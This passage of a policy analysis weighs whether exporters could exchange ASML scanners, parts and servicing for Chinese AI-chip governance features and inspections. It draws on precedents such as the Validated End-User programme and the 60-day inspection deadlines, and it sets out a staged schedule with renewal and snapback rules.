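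The best evidence on the other side is a *Financial Times* investigation, described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. SMIC and other fabs have fitted better wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems to their ASML scanners without ASML's help. Some of the parts came from scanners dismantled outside China, and the independent engineers who installed them included former lithography specialists. Replacing a wafer stage is demanding because the machine's overlay depends on the stage.

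However, those fabs could still get basic maintenance from ASML, which export rules allow. Their success shows that Chinese engineers can do difficult work on a scanner that is otherwise in good order. It is weaker evidence that they could maintain hundreds of scanners alone, without official parts or software. China's own light sources are still unproven as replacements for Cymer's, and its new scanner maker also depends on foreign suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that many critical components of the Aishengna scanner come from Japan and that supply delays have held back production.

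The two sides may disagree partly because they mean different things by failure. A scanner that has drifted out of alignment could be useless for 7nm chips and still print 28nm ones for years. Chipmakers elsewhere use refurbished parts to keep much older lithography machines in service, as Powers (2023) explains for ASML. China's scanners seem more likely to decline over several years, starting with the most demanding layers, than to all stop working within one year, but nobody has tried running a large fleet of immersion scanners without ASML.

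The exporters may not be able to switch the scanners off from abroad, either. Evertiq's *ASML* relays a Bloomberg report that ASML told the Dutch government it could disable its EUV machines remotely, but the report doesn't extend this claim to the DUV scanners that China has.

### The American withdrawal from YMTC

The closest thing to a test began in October 2022, when Washington barred US persons from supporting advanced Chinese fabs. The South China Morning Post reported that Lam Research and KLA pulled their American engineers off equipment at the flash memory maker YMTC. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says the two companies withdrew dozens of support staff and paused upgrades. Several core American employees who had helped develop YMTC's process also resigned. TrendForce expected YMTC to have trouble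 improving its technology and expanding production.

By 2023, YMTC was asking Chinese toolmakers to copy parts for its Lam machines and looking for foreign companies outside the United States to maintain them, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties with domestic supplier*. One source said that if these efforts failed, poor maintenance would gradually lower YMTC's yields and could threaten its survival.

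TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) describes YMTC as still able to compete with Samsung and Micron, with Chinese machines taking over more of the major production steps. But its chips had 232 layers of memory cells, the same number as the product it launched just before the controls. The withdrawal may have slowed YMTC without stopping it.

Losing scanner support could hurt Chinese chipmakers more than losing American help hurt YMTC. YMTC lost help mainly with etch, deposition and inspection. Chinese companies were already fairly strong in etch and deposition, and ASML kept supporting YMTC's scanners. Flash memory also depends less than AI processors do on printing very fine lines, because it can gain capacity by stacking more layers.

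### What ASML would leave behind

@lithos_graphein argues that a complete withdrawal would help China more than hurt it. He values the 350 immersion scanners at more than $25 billion and says they produce data that even the fabs running them can't see. ASML uses such data to improve its designs. Once ASML had gone, Aishengna could study the machines and collect their data. He thinks the company could then build the scanners that China is barred from buying, and he calls this irreversible.

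China already has the scanners and could take one apart today, but the evidence so far suggests that copying one would be hard. TrendForce (2025) reports an unconfirmed allegation that Chinese engineers damaged an ASML DUV machine while studying it and had to ask ASML for help. A Chinese columnist cited by Asia Times warns that removing one of the two wafer stages without factory calibration can destroy an alignment that field engineers can't easily restore. Even after studying the parts, China would need companies able to make them. An EUV scanner relies on about 5,000 suppliers, according to War on the Rocks, and many of them develop their parts jointly with ASML. An immersion scanner is simpler, but it also depends on specialised suppliers.

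The data is the more original part of the argument, though Aishengna would first have to unlock the data that ASML now hides. Even if @lithos_graphein is only partly right, cutting off support would do some harm to the exporters as well as China, so Beijing could reasonably wonder whether they would do it. That is also a reason not to stop support over a minor breach, since ASML could not recover its secrets by resuming support a year later.

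### Fifty scanners after a breach

Suppose China received 50 more scanners, used a tenth of their time for AI chips and then broke the agreement. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, one scanner has enough capacity for 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year. A tenth of the 50 scanners' time would cover about 20,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* says that many wafers would be enough for millions of accelerators, even at a 50 percent yield.

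If r is the share of a scanner's output that remains one year after support ends, and the decline continues at the same rate, the scanner's total work over three years is:

years of full output = (1 − r³) / (−ln r)

| Output left after one year | Years of full output from each scanner | AI chips from the 50 scanners in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.33 | 2.5 million |
| 50 percent | 1.26 | 9.5 million |
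| 90 percent | 2.57 | 19 million |
| 100 percent (support continues) | 3 | 23 million |

The first row is close to the prediction that tools would fail within a year. Even then, the added scanners could supply more than twice as many Ascend 950s as Huawei will probably make in 2026. If the tools decayed slowly, China would lose less than a fifth of the output it would have had with full support.

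As before, these are upper limits. If memory were still as scarce as it is now, the 50 scanners would add almost nothing.

The rest of China's fleet matters because Beijing could give AI chips priority and let other production shrink. The highest estimate of China's present advanced output, 60,000 wafers a month, needs about 15 scanners. With the fastest decay in the table, a fleet of 400 scanners would take about 13 months to shrink to 15. Without the extra 50, it would reach that level only 16 days sooner. If half of the output survived each year, the fleet would take almost five years to shrink to 15, and the extra scanners would account for ten weeks of that.

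These figures somewhat overstate what China would keep. They are based on the assumption that any surviving scanner can do 7nm work, but many would probably lose their alignment before they stopped running. Moving scanners between fabs without ASML would also be hard. But engineers could keep some machines running with parts from others.

A few dozen more scanners would hardly change how long China could maintain its present output of AI chips. They would matter much more if it wanted the 500,000 extra advanced wafers a month that some of its planners reportedly have in mind. Because present AI chip output needs few scanners, the penalty for a breach is also weaker. Ending support would first reduce China's output of memory and older chips, and AI chip output might not fall for years unless the scanners failed very quickly.

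### When keeping the agreement pays

China would have a reason to keep its obligations for as long as future access was worth more to it than breaking away. Let v be the value to Beijing of a year's access, after subtracting the cost of living with inspections and governance features. Let G be the gain from breaking away, such as the freedom to make unmonitored chips. If a Chinese substitute will be ready in T years, the agreement can last while:

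v × (d + d² + … + d^T) > G

Here d is δ × (1 − p), where p is the yearly chance of an unprovoked cut-off. The next table shows how large G, measured in years of access, could be before Beijing would do better to break the agreement. It assumes that Beijing values next year's access at 90 percent of this year's.

| Substitute ready in | 5 percent chance of an unprovoked cut-off each year | 20 percent chance |
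|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 5 years | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 years | 4.7 years | 2.5 years |

China keeps a scanner that has already arrived, whether or not it honors the agreement, so the scanner adds to v only through the support it needs. But it adds to G, because it lets China make more chips outside the agreement. Parts and servicing add to v but not to G, provided that China can't stockpile them.

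The condition gets harder to meet as time passes. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that the bank expects China to make immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years. If that is right, the first two rows are the relevant ones, and the incentive will move from the second towards the first even if nothing else changes. After that, support for the old ASML fleet would still have some value, but new scanners would have much less.

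The calculation also assumes that China always loses its access after a breach. If Beijing thought the exporters had only an even chance of acting together, it would expect to lose half as much, and 3.2 years would fall to 1.6. A breach that inspectors missed for a year would give China another year of access on top of the unmonitored chips.

Aarne and Petrie approach the question from the other end. In an appendix on the stability of agreements, they compare keeping an agreement with defection, which means secretly breaking it for an advantage in AI. They assume that once the other side finds out, both abandon restraint and race. They set the value of mutual cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Neither side gains by defecting first if:

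value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first defector wins < 1

In the example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The 10 percent figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these numbers, defection benefits only a state with more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning were worth 2, the threshold would drop to 56 percent. Quick detection makes such odds unlikely, since the other side can respond before the defector builds a lead.

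That result is encouraging, especially for an agreement with China, which is behind in computing power, but it depends on both sides holding back. In the exchange, only China would accept limits on its chips, so Beijing would gain less from cooperating, and the race that is supposed to deter it from defecting would already be under way. If Beijing valued the one-sided deal at 0.4 instead of 1, a 30 percent chance of winning would tempt it to defect.

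Access to chipmaking tools could make China more or less likely to keep the agreement. Continued access gives Beijing more reason to cooperate, but any machines it keeps after a breach improve its chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe understates how tempting defection would be.

### The case for denial

McGuire's first argument against selling China more chipmaking tools is that the United States can restrict China's supply of AI chips only while China can't make enough of its own. If the tool controls fail, he argues, the chip controls will fail too, and the United States will lose its lead in everything that depends on chips, including AI models and advanced weapons. He also considers chipmaking tools the hardest machines in the world to copy.

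McGuire also has evidence that denial works. In 2019 China's most advanced logic process was two generations behind the industry leaders. By November 2025 it was three behind, and the best process China could run without a shortage of capacity was five behind. McGuire calculates from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that Huawei's best AI chip will fall from 20 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's best to 4 percent by the end of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's chip output at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led industry. The United States therefore has little reason to give China more machines.

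The commitment problem strengthens this case, because China would get machines it could keep in return for features it could stop building into its chips. Exporters who refuse to sell a scanner can license the sale a year later if they change their minds, but they can't take back one they have sold. Scanners would also help China make more ordinary chips, which an agreement on AI chips wouldn't address. McGuire cites a projection that China's share of world output of chips made with 28nm and older processes will rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027, and he fears this would let Beijing disrupt other countries' supplies.

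Supporters of a trade reply that the exporters' advantage is shrinking, so they should use it while Beijing still wants their tools. UBS's forecast supports this view, as does American Affairs, which predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to use Chinese machines for half of its tools, even without government support. If an exporting government refused to trade until China had its own scanners, it would delay Chinese production, perhaps by several valuable years, but it would then have nothing left to bargain with and no inspectors in the fabs.

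@lithos_graphein disagrees that the advantage is shrinking. He writes that "time is Washington's friend", because the chips China makes with its present scanners will become obsolete. But he would keep selling China some scanners, so he doesn't fully agree with either side.

The larger problem with trading early is that the exporters' advantage is shrinking, so China's compliance would be temporary. If China kept the governance features because it needed ASML's machines, it could drop them once Aishengna's were good enough. An early trade would make more sense if the exporters also received something that outlasts the deal. A full account of China's production lines and AI chips would still be useful after a breach, and chips with sealed-in limits might stay limited for a while.

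McGuire has the better argument at present on new scanners, because China would keep them even if it later abandoned the governance features. His case is weaker on servicing. Ending it would reduce China's AI chip output soon only if scanners failed quickly, and YMTC's experience and the grey-market repairs suggest that they might not. A conditional promise to continue servicing also gives away less than selling new scanners, because the exporters could stop servicing if China broke the agreement.

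### Selling finished chips instead

The exporters could offer AI chips instead of the machines that make them. Washington could license Nvidia's chips without asking the Dutch or Japanese. The commitment problem would also be smaller, because chips become outdated after several years and can't make more chips.

Imported AI chips would still be useful after a breach. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) notes that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before Washington tightened its rules in 2023. Chips would also add computing power sooner than scanners would. The up to about 750,000 H200s that Washington approved for Chinese buyers would have roughly 85 percent of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Fifty scanners would add little in their first year but could add far more by 2030.

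Phillips-Robins and Tan want the United States to limit the quality and quantity of the chips it sells to China. Exports would be no better than the best chip China makes in commercial volume, and the United States would keep a fixed lead in total computing power. They estimate the lead is now between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggest aiming for 8 or 9 to 1. A rule from January 2026 allows China to buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do, possibly 2 million chips. They consider this too generous. Representative John Moolenaar would stop sales whenever the lead fell below 10 to 1. Limits like these are easier to apply to chips than to scanners, because limiting scanners requires estimating how many chips each one will produce.

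Sellers of finished chips can also build in governance features themselves. Nvidia could add location checks or a limit on cluster size and test them before shipping, without inspectors at SMIC. But those features would cover only the imported chips. To cover Huawei's chips too, the exporters would have to make sales of Nvidia chips conditional on China building governance features into its own chips.

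Beijing would probably not give up much for that, judging by its reluctance to let in the approved H200s. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the H200's processing power about 32 percent above that of Huawei's 910C, so it would have exceeded their limit on quality. The chips they consider safe to sell would be even less attractive to Beijing.

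## Staging, renewing and withdrawing access

Handing over everything on the first day would leave the exporters with nothing to withhold if China broke the agreement. They could instead grant access in stages, license it for short periods and keep the ability to withdraw it. The US government has tried versions of all three with chip technology in China since 2007.

### SMIC as a trusted customer

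In June 2007 the US Commerce Department created the Validated End-User programme, which let approved Chinese companies receive certain controlled American goods without a separate licence for each purchase. That October, SMIC was among the first five companies to qualify. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *New BIS Program Changes Export Rules on Targeted Products* (2007), SMIC could receive chipmaking tools, chemicals and raw materials at sites in four cities. In return it agreed to on-site reviews by American officials.

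Like the exchange, the programme traded access to tools for inspections. But SMIC had promised inspections that only Beijing could authorise. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), an audit for Congress, reports that in the same month China's Ministry of Commerce forbade Chinese companies to host foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. The ministry also asked Washington to approve no more companies until the two governments had agreed how the reviews would work.

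The United States and China did not reach an agreement on auditing companies until January 2009. The trade newsletter WTTL's *VEU Deal with Chinese Could Clear Five More Applications* (2009) reported that American officials could audit a company's compliance records and interview its staff, whereas an older agreement on checking shipments allowed only physical inspection. China's commerce ministry insisted on arranging and supervising the audits, according to China Business Review's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*. American officials later told GAO that the reviews had begun. The text of the agreement is secret, so outsiders can't judge how much the reviewers saw.

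Few buyers used the programme at first. By June 2008 only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment and materials had received any, and the programme covered about 6 percent of American exports of chipmaking equipment to China. To make reviews possible, the Commerce Department had asked the Chinese companies to get an extra certificate from Beijing for their purchases, and some suppliers kept using their old licences to avoid the delay. According to China Business Review, Chinese buyers saw more risk than reward in the additional American scrutiny.

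SMIC's status had no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) extended it to another SMIC facility, then ended it in December 2016. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) says that SMIC had asked to leave and that the change was "not in response to activities of concern". A permission with no end date can easily outlast the policy behind it. The Congressional Research Service reports that AMEC, the Chinese maker of etch tools, kept the same status until December 2024, more than two years after Washington set out to restrict all advanced chipmaking in China.

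The exporters should settle the inspection terms with Beijing before delivering any tools. Otherwise, SMIC could receive tools for 15 months before the two governments agree on how to check them.

### The 60-day deadlines

For more than two years before October 2022, the Chinese government did not let American officials check how any Chinese company was using controlled goods. *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (Axelrod, 2023), testimony by the official then in charge of export enforcement, explains how Washington changed this. If a government did not allow a check within 60 days of a request, Washington could put the company on the Unverified List, which removes licence exceptions and adds paperwork. After another 60 days without a check, it could move the company to the much more restrictive Entity List.

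The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) added 31 Chinese organisations, including YMTC and a subsidiary of NAURA, to the first list on the day the policy began. Over the next year, American officials completed more than 130 checks in China. The journalist Shepardson reported that 25 of 28 organisations came off the list after checks in late 2022.

In this case, Washington threatened named companies with a penalty that Beijing could prevent by allowing a visit, and gave China nothing new in return. Axelrod says the policy led directly to the improvement. The sweeping chip controls of the same day may also have affected Beijing's decision, but his explanation is convincing because Beijing changed course quickly after a long refusal.

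The checks still covered very little. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that officials selected 62 shipments to China and Hong Kong for checks after delivery in the 2022 financial year, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. Even the highest of these was only about one export in 8,000. The law firm Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach* notes that China requires officials to visit within 180 days of shipment, compared with up to five years in other countries. Scanners run for much longer than that, so the right to inspect one should last for its whole working life.

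### Annual licences for Samsung and SK Hynix

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and their fabs had the same standing permission that SMIC once had. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) gave them 120 days' notice that this permission would end. The Bureau expected to receive 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result. The two companies must now obtain American licences every year to install American equipment in China, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

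Annual licences gave Washington a regular chance to refuse, but it neither sought nor received anything from Beijing. The case is mainly useful for showing how fabs behave when their access is uncertain. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are spending more on equipment at their Chinese flash memory plants through 2027. Annual licences evidently don't stop a fab from investing when demand for its chips is strong. The companies may also be buying early in case a later licence doesn't come, and a Chinese fab would probably do the same on those terms.

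In November 2026 American officials were holding up licences for tools that SK Hynix needs to expand its plant in Dalian. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) says the delay has complicated the company's plans to build plants in New York, which it hoped to fund partly from production in Dalian. If a company from an allied country can't count on its licences, SMIC would have even less reason to expect good behaviour to secure its own.

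### Design software and the paused affiliates rule

In July 2025 the United States dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software, imposed only about two months earlier, in return for rare earth magnets. Each government lifted a recent restriction of its own, and companies in both countries regained supplies they had been buying before. The trade was quick partly because it was easy to check. An American carmaker knows whether its magnets have arrived, but finding out whether a batch of Ascend chips has working governance features takes inspectors and laboratories.

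A second trade that year included a real snapback. In November 2025, Washington suspended its rule on affiliates of Entity List companies as part of a truce with Beijing. The suspension was to last one year, after which the rule would return indefinitely (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Covington (2025), a law firm, called this an "automatic snap-back" because the restrictions would return on 10 November 2026 unless officials acted to stop them.

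The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the return of the expanded controls by two months. On the same day, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, also by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Later in November, the ministry extended its suspension of some other controls on exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

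These extensions show that Beijing will accept a concession that expires automatically, at least when it can make its own concessions expire at about the same time. They also show the weakness of an automatic snapback, which officials can postpone if they want to keep a truce going.

### Incentives for a partner and for a rival

In *Economic Incentives and International Cooperation*, Long (1991) examined how the United States used technology as an incentive for China from 1978 to 1986. He argues that long-term incentive programmes are more common in international relations than people generally recognise. He returned to the subject in a book, *Economic Incentives and Bilateral Cooperation* (1996).

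Long counts something as cooperation only if one state adjusts its policy to help another reach its goals. The 60-day deadlines meet this standard, because Beijing began allowing checks that it had refused for two years. The Validated End-User programme meets it in part, because Beijing eventually allowed supervised audits. Annual licences for the South Korean fabs don't meet it, because Washington didn't ask China to change its policy.

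Long's period is a poor guide to how large an incentive Washington would offer now. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, both countries saw the Soviet Union as a threat, so American technology that strengthened China also served an American purpose. Under the proposed exchange, every scanner would strengthen a rival in AI, the field the agreement is meant to govern. A steady supply might still give Chinese fabs a reason to want good relations, as it could then. But the exporters would have to keep the supply smaller and watch its effects more closely than they would with a partner.

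### Why small steps can hold a bargain together

Schwarz and Sonin (2008), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, study a bargain in which a weaker party pays a potential attacker to stay peaceful, and neither can bind itself to keep a promise. A continuous stream of small payments works better than a single large one, because the attacker always has another payment to lose and can't take all the money and then attack. They show that such a stream can keep the peace even when the payments make the attacker stronger. This helps with the commitment problem, in which what China receives today improves its position tomorrow.

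To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the exporters plan to send China 20 scanners, each worth 1 unit to Beijing, and that dropping the governance features and inspections would be worth 2 units a year to Beijing. If all 20 arrive at once, China gains 2 units a year by breaking the agreement and loses nothing. If four arrive each year for five years, China stands to lose the remaining deliveries for most of that period. The table compares its gains and losses over the rest of the five years if it breaks the agreement just after a delivery. The last column also includes the loss of servicing worth 3 units a year.

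| China breaks the agreement after the delivery in | Gain from breaking | Loss if only scanners stop | Loss if servicing stops too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 16 | 31 |
| Year 2 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Year 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| Year 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Year 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If the bargain offers only scanners, China has no reason to comply after the last delivery. Exporters who foresee this won't send the last batch. The batch before it then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies to it and every earlier batch. Servicing avoids this problem because it has no final delivery. As long as a year of servicing is worth more to Beijing than a year without the obligations, China has a reason to keep complying after the fifth year.

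Small steps work less well for machines, because the exporters can't send less than a whole scanner. By 2030, scanners could be what limits China's AI chip output, so even one could be a large step. The exporters can partly get around this by delivering the scanner at once but requiring China to get a new permission each year to keep it running well.

Schwarz and Sonin also explain why a threat can work better when it only creates a risk of disaster. Others may not believe a threat that would badly hurt the party carrying it out, but that party can still take a smaller step that makes the disaster somewhat more likely. For example, Beijing might doubt that the exporters would pull every ASML engineer out of China over a late report, but it would more readily believe that they would shorten the next licence from twelve months to three.

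Beijing could breach the agreement in small steps. It could delay an inspection visit, then dispute a wafer count, then exempt a military customer, and each time the exporters might decide that the breach was too small to justify ending the agreement. They should therefore decide in advance how they would respond to small breaches.

### A sample schedule

The schedule below assumes that the three exporting governments have agreed on a snapback and that American law still lets officials license the items. The dates and thresholds are proposals.

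| | Stage 1: servicing for a registry | Stage 2: parts for attestation | Stage 3: scanners for verified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2029 |
| What the exporters provide | Licences for Dutch and Japanese repair and calibration at named fabs | American spare parts and repairs at the same fabs | Two immersion scanners a year, up to a total of six |
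| What China provides | A registry of new AI chips, a list of production lines and access for visits | Continuous wafer counts, and basic attestation on every new AI chip | Stronger attestation, location checks and chip sampling, covering every advanced fab |
| Test for the next step | For two quarters in a row, the list matches suppliers' records and every requested visit takes place | For four quarters in a row, inspectors can explain all but 1 percent of wafers, and every chip tested at packaging can attest | Inspectors certify full coverage before each pair of scanners ships |
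| Renewal | Every 1 July | Every 1 July | Every 1 July, with a full review after the sixth scanner |
| Response to a small breach | Three-month licences until China corrects it | Parts only for repairs already under way | No further scanners, and three-month licences for support |
| Response to deliberate concealment | Servicing licences end at the fabs involved | Parts and servicing end at all the named fabs | All support ends at every advanced fab |

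The demands in Stage 1 are small because its main purpose is to find out whether visits happen on time before the exporters provide anything they currently withhold. The Netherlands and Japan would begin requiring licences for servicing at the start of this stage, so that there are licences to renew.

In Stage 2, the exporters could send parts to the toolmakers' own depots in China rather than to SMIC, which would make it harder for a fab to build up a private stock. There is a precedent in the Validated End-User programme, whose first five companies included the Chinese subsidiary of Applied Materials. The subsidiary could receive spare parts for the machines it maintained for its customers.

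A tolerance of 1 percent is demanding, but if China makes 20,000 advanced wafers a month, 200 could still go missing each month without China failing the test. In the middle case, those wafers would be enough for almost 80,000 accelerators a year. Inspectors could start with a looser tolerance while they learn how many wafers a fab normally spoils, but the exporters should not move to Stage 3 until they have tightened it.

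The scanners in Stage 3 would be NXT:1980i models if the MATCH Act has made those hard to obtain by then. If it hasn't, they would have to be NXT:2000i models to be worth much to Beijing, and the exporters should also ask for a cap on cluster size. Six machines would add less than 2 percent to China's estimated fleet of 350. Huawei's Ascend 970, which would carry the stronger attestation, should be available by July 2029. The exporters should postpone Stage 3 if the chip or its protection is late. They could also stop permanently at Stage 2 and still have a worthwhile agreement.

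Renewal in July would give an American president who took office in January 2029 more than five months to review the agreement before having to decide.

The schedule for a refused inspection could copy the 60-day deadlines of 2022. If Beijing had not allowed a visit after 60 days, new deliveries to that fab would stop, and after another 60 days the fab's servicing licences would end. Beijing has responded well to such a rule once before, and both sides would know the dates in advance.

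### Who has to act at renewal

The exporters have to decide what happens if they do nothing on the renewal date. If access continued automatically, restoring the controls would require three governments to act at about the same time, and they might fail to. If access lapsed automatically, as with the affiliates rule, they could enforce the agreement by doing nothing, but a slow ministry or a dispute over tariffs could end China's access even if China had complied. If each government had a 95 percent chance of finishing its renewal on time, and the delays were independent, all three would finish on time only 86 percent of the time. China would then face a 14 percent chance each year of losing access despite complying.

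Tying renewal to the inspectors' certificate would be better. The licences would renew automatically if the inspectors certified that China had passed the year's tests, and would lapse otherwise. Governments could still override the result, but they would have to do so openly and give reasons.

The voting rules of the Validated End-User programme are also worth copying. The American agencies on its review committee had to agree unanimously to admit a company but could remove one by majority vote. Similarly, two of the three exporting governments could suspend access, while all three would have to agree to restore it. Each would promise in advance to follow a majority decision to suspend.

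### Ways to keep access revocable

Annual licences are the simplest option, and officials already know how to run them. They can control support and machines that haven't shipped, but not scanners already in a fab. Very short licences would also be impractical, because a fab takes years to plan and build, and few companies would base one on permissions that expire every two months.

Metering replacement parts would give the exporters more control. A supplier would deliver parts in proportion to a machine's recorded use and collect the worn ones. If a part lasts for a million exposures, a scanner that processes 4,000 wafers a month, with 35 exposures each, would need a new one about every seven months. If SMIC hid a fifth of its wafers by reporting fewer exposures, it would receive a fifth fewer parts than it needed. Metering would discourage false reports as long as SMIC couldn't buy the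 same parts on the grey market or make them in China.

A lease probably wouldn't let ASML recover a scanner after a serious breach. ASML would remain the legal owner, but its engineers would need the Chinese government's permission to spend weeks dismantling the machine in a Chinese fab. A lease would be more useful if it came with a deposit, held in a bank outside China, that Beijing would lose if it kept the machine. Deposits covering the full value of six scanners, at about $70 million each, would total about $420 million. That is less than half the registered capital of Aishengna, so it would not deter Beijing from a breach it considered important, but it could compensate ASML.

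Remote disabling would come closest to taking a scanner back. ASML may not be able to do this with the scanners China already has, but a new one could come with software that needs a fresh code every few months. Chinese engineers would have years of physical access to try to defeat it, and a mistaken shutdown could stop production of ordinary chips as well as AI chips. Beijing would also regard the code as a foreign-controlled off switch inside a Chinese fab. It might accept one only if the exporters agreed to a fixed rule about when ASML had to issue the next code.

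| Device | What the exporters could take back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual licences | Future deliveries and support | Officials may delay them for unrelated reasons |
| Metered parts | Reliable operation, over months | Grey-market and Chinese substitutes |
| Leasing with a deposit | Money, and perhaps the machine | China can keep the machine and lose the deposit |
| Remote disabling | The use of the machine, at once | Chinese engineers might defeat it, and Beijing would probably refuse it |

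Combining metered parts with annual licences looks like the most practical choice. The exporters could add deposits for scanners, but should not rely on a remote switch.

### What revocability costs

The obvious objection is that Beijing will concede less for access that is easier to withdraw. A scanner is worth less to SMIC if ASML could shut it down next year. Beijing may also respond by spending more on replacements, which would shorten the agreement.

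The objection is largely correct, but it assumes that Beijing cares only about whether the exporters can withdraw access. Their reasons for withdrawing it also matter, because compliance protects China's supply only if a breach is the sole ground for withdrawal. The exporters can therefore make an offer more valuable without making it permanent by limiting the grounds for withdrawal, giving notice, and paying compensation if they withdraw access without cause. They could fund the compensation from a deposit of their own.

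Letting fabs hold a three-month reserve of parts would also keep a bureaucratic delay or a short political dispute from stopping production. But it would delay the effect of a justified snapback too. At the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, Huawei would make about 270,000 Ascend 950s in three months, so the exporters would have to accept roughly that much extra production after a breach. A year's reserve would allow four times as many extra chips and remove most of the pressure on Beijing to settle quickly.

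Permanence alone doesn't make access attractive, judging by how little companies used their Validated End-User approvals in the first year. SMIC might value a revocable licence for parts it badly needs more than a permanent one for tools it can already buy.

Beijing could also keep its own commitments revocable, as it does with its controls on exports to the United States. It could license the inspectors for a year at a time and let their access lapse if the exporters stopped sending parts without cause. This would reassure Beijing, but a dispute over one late shipment could close the fabs to inspectors. The exporters should insist that some obligations continue during a dispute, especially those covering the wafer counters and the registry, when they would most need to know what the fabs were making.

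### Signs that an agreement is failing

Most early signs of failure will have an innocent explanation, so the exporters should agree in advance on what would make each one serious.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What would make it serious |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' visits start late | Holidays, permits or maintenance | The delays occur mostly at the same few fabs |
| A fab orders more parts than its recorded exposures require | Early failures | The worn parts don't come back |
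| A fab stops ordering parts | Lower production | Its output stays the same, so it must have another source |
| More wafers go missing | A new process that spoils more of them | The gap remains after yields have improved |
| Fewer chips have working attestation | A software fault | The faulty chips went to the same customers |
| Chinese scanners take over 28nm production | Normal progress by Aishengna | Nobody can say where the ASML scanners have gone |
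| Renewals become shorter | Negotiators need more time | Neither side will discuss a full year |

If SMIC needed less help from ASML each year, future access would be worth less to Beijing, which would then have less reason to keep the governance features. The exporters could easily misread the fall in orders, because they might welcome sending fewer parts to China.

The exporters may also neglect their own part of the agreement. Of the 642 post-delivery checks that American officials approved for China and Hong Kong in the 2020 to 2024 financial years, the Inspector General found 99 still open in the Bureau's records. Officials had never carried out 23 of them. In 13 other cases, the results were unsatisfactory but officials didn't put the Chinese companies on a watch list. The Bureau's managers learned of the problem from the auditors. A similar backlog could leave a breach undetected for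 years even if Beijing let every inspector in, so someone outside the Bureau should review the inspectors' work at each renewal.

Another warning would be a long period in which Washington penalised nobody. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that the Bureau added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but none between October 2025 and late June 2026. The pause may have been a deliberate part of the truce with Beijing. But if exporting governments withheld penalties to protect wider trade talks, Beijing would have good reason to doubt that they would use the snapback.
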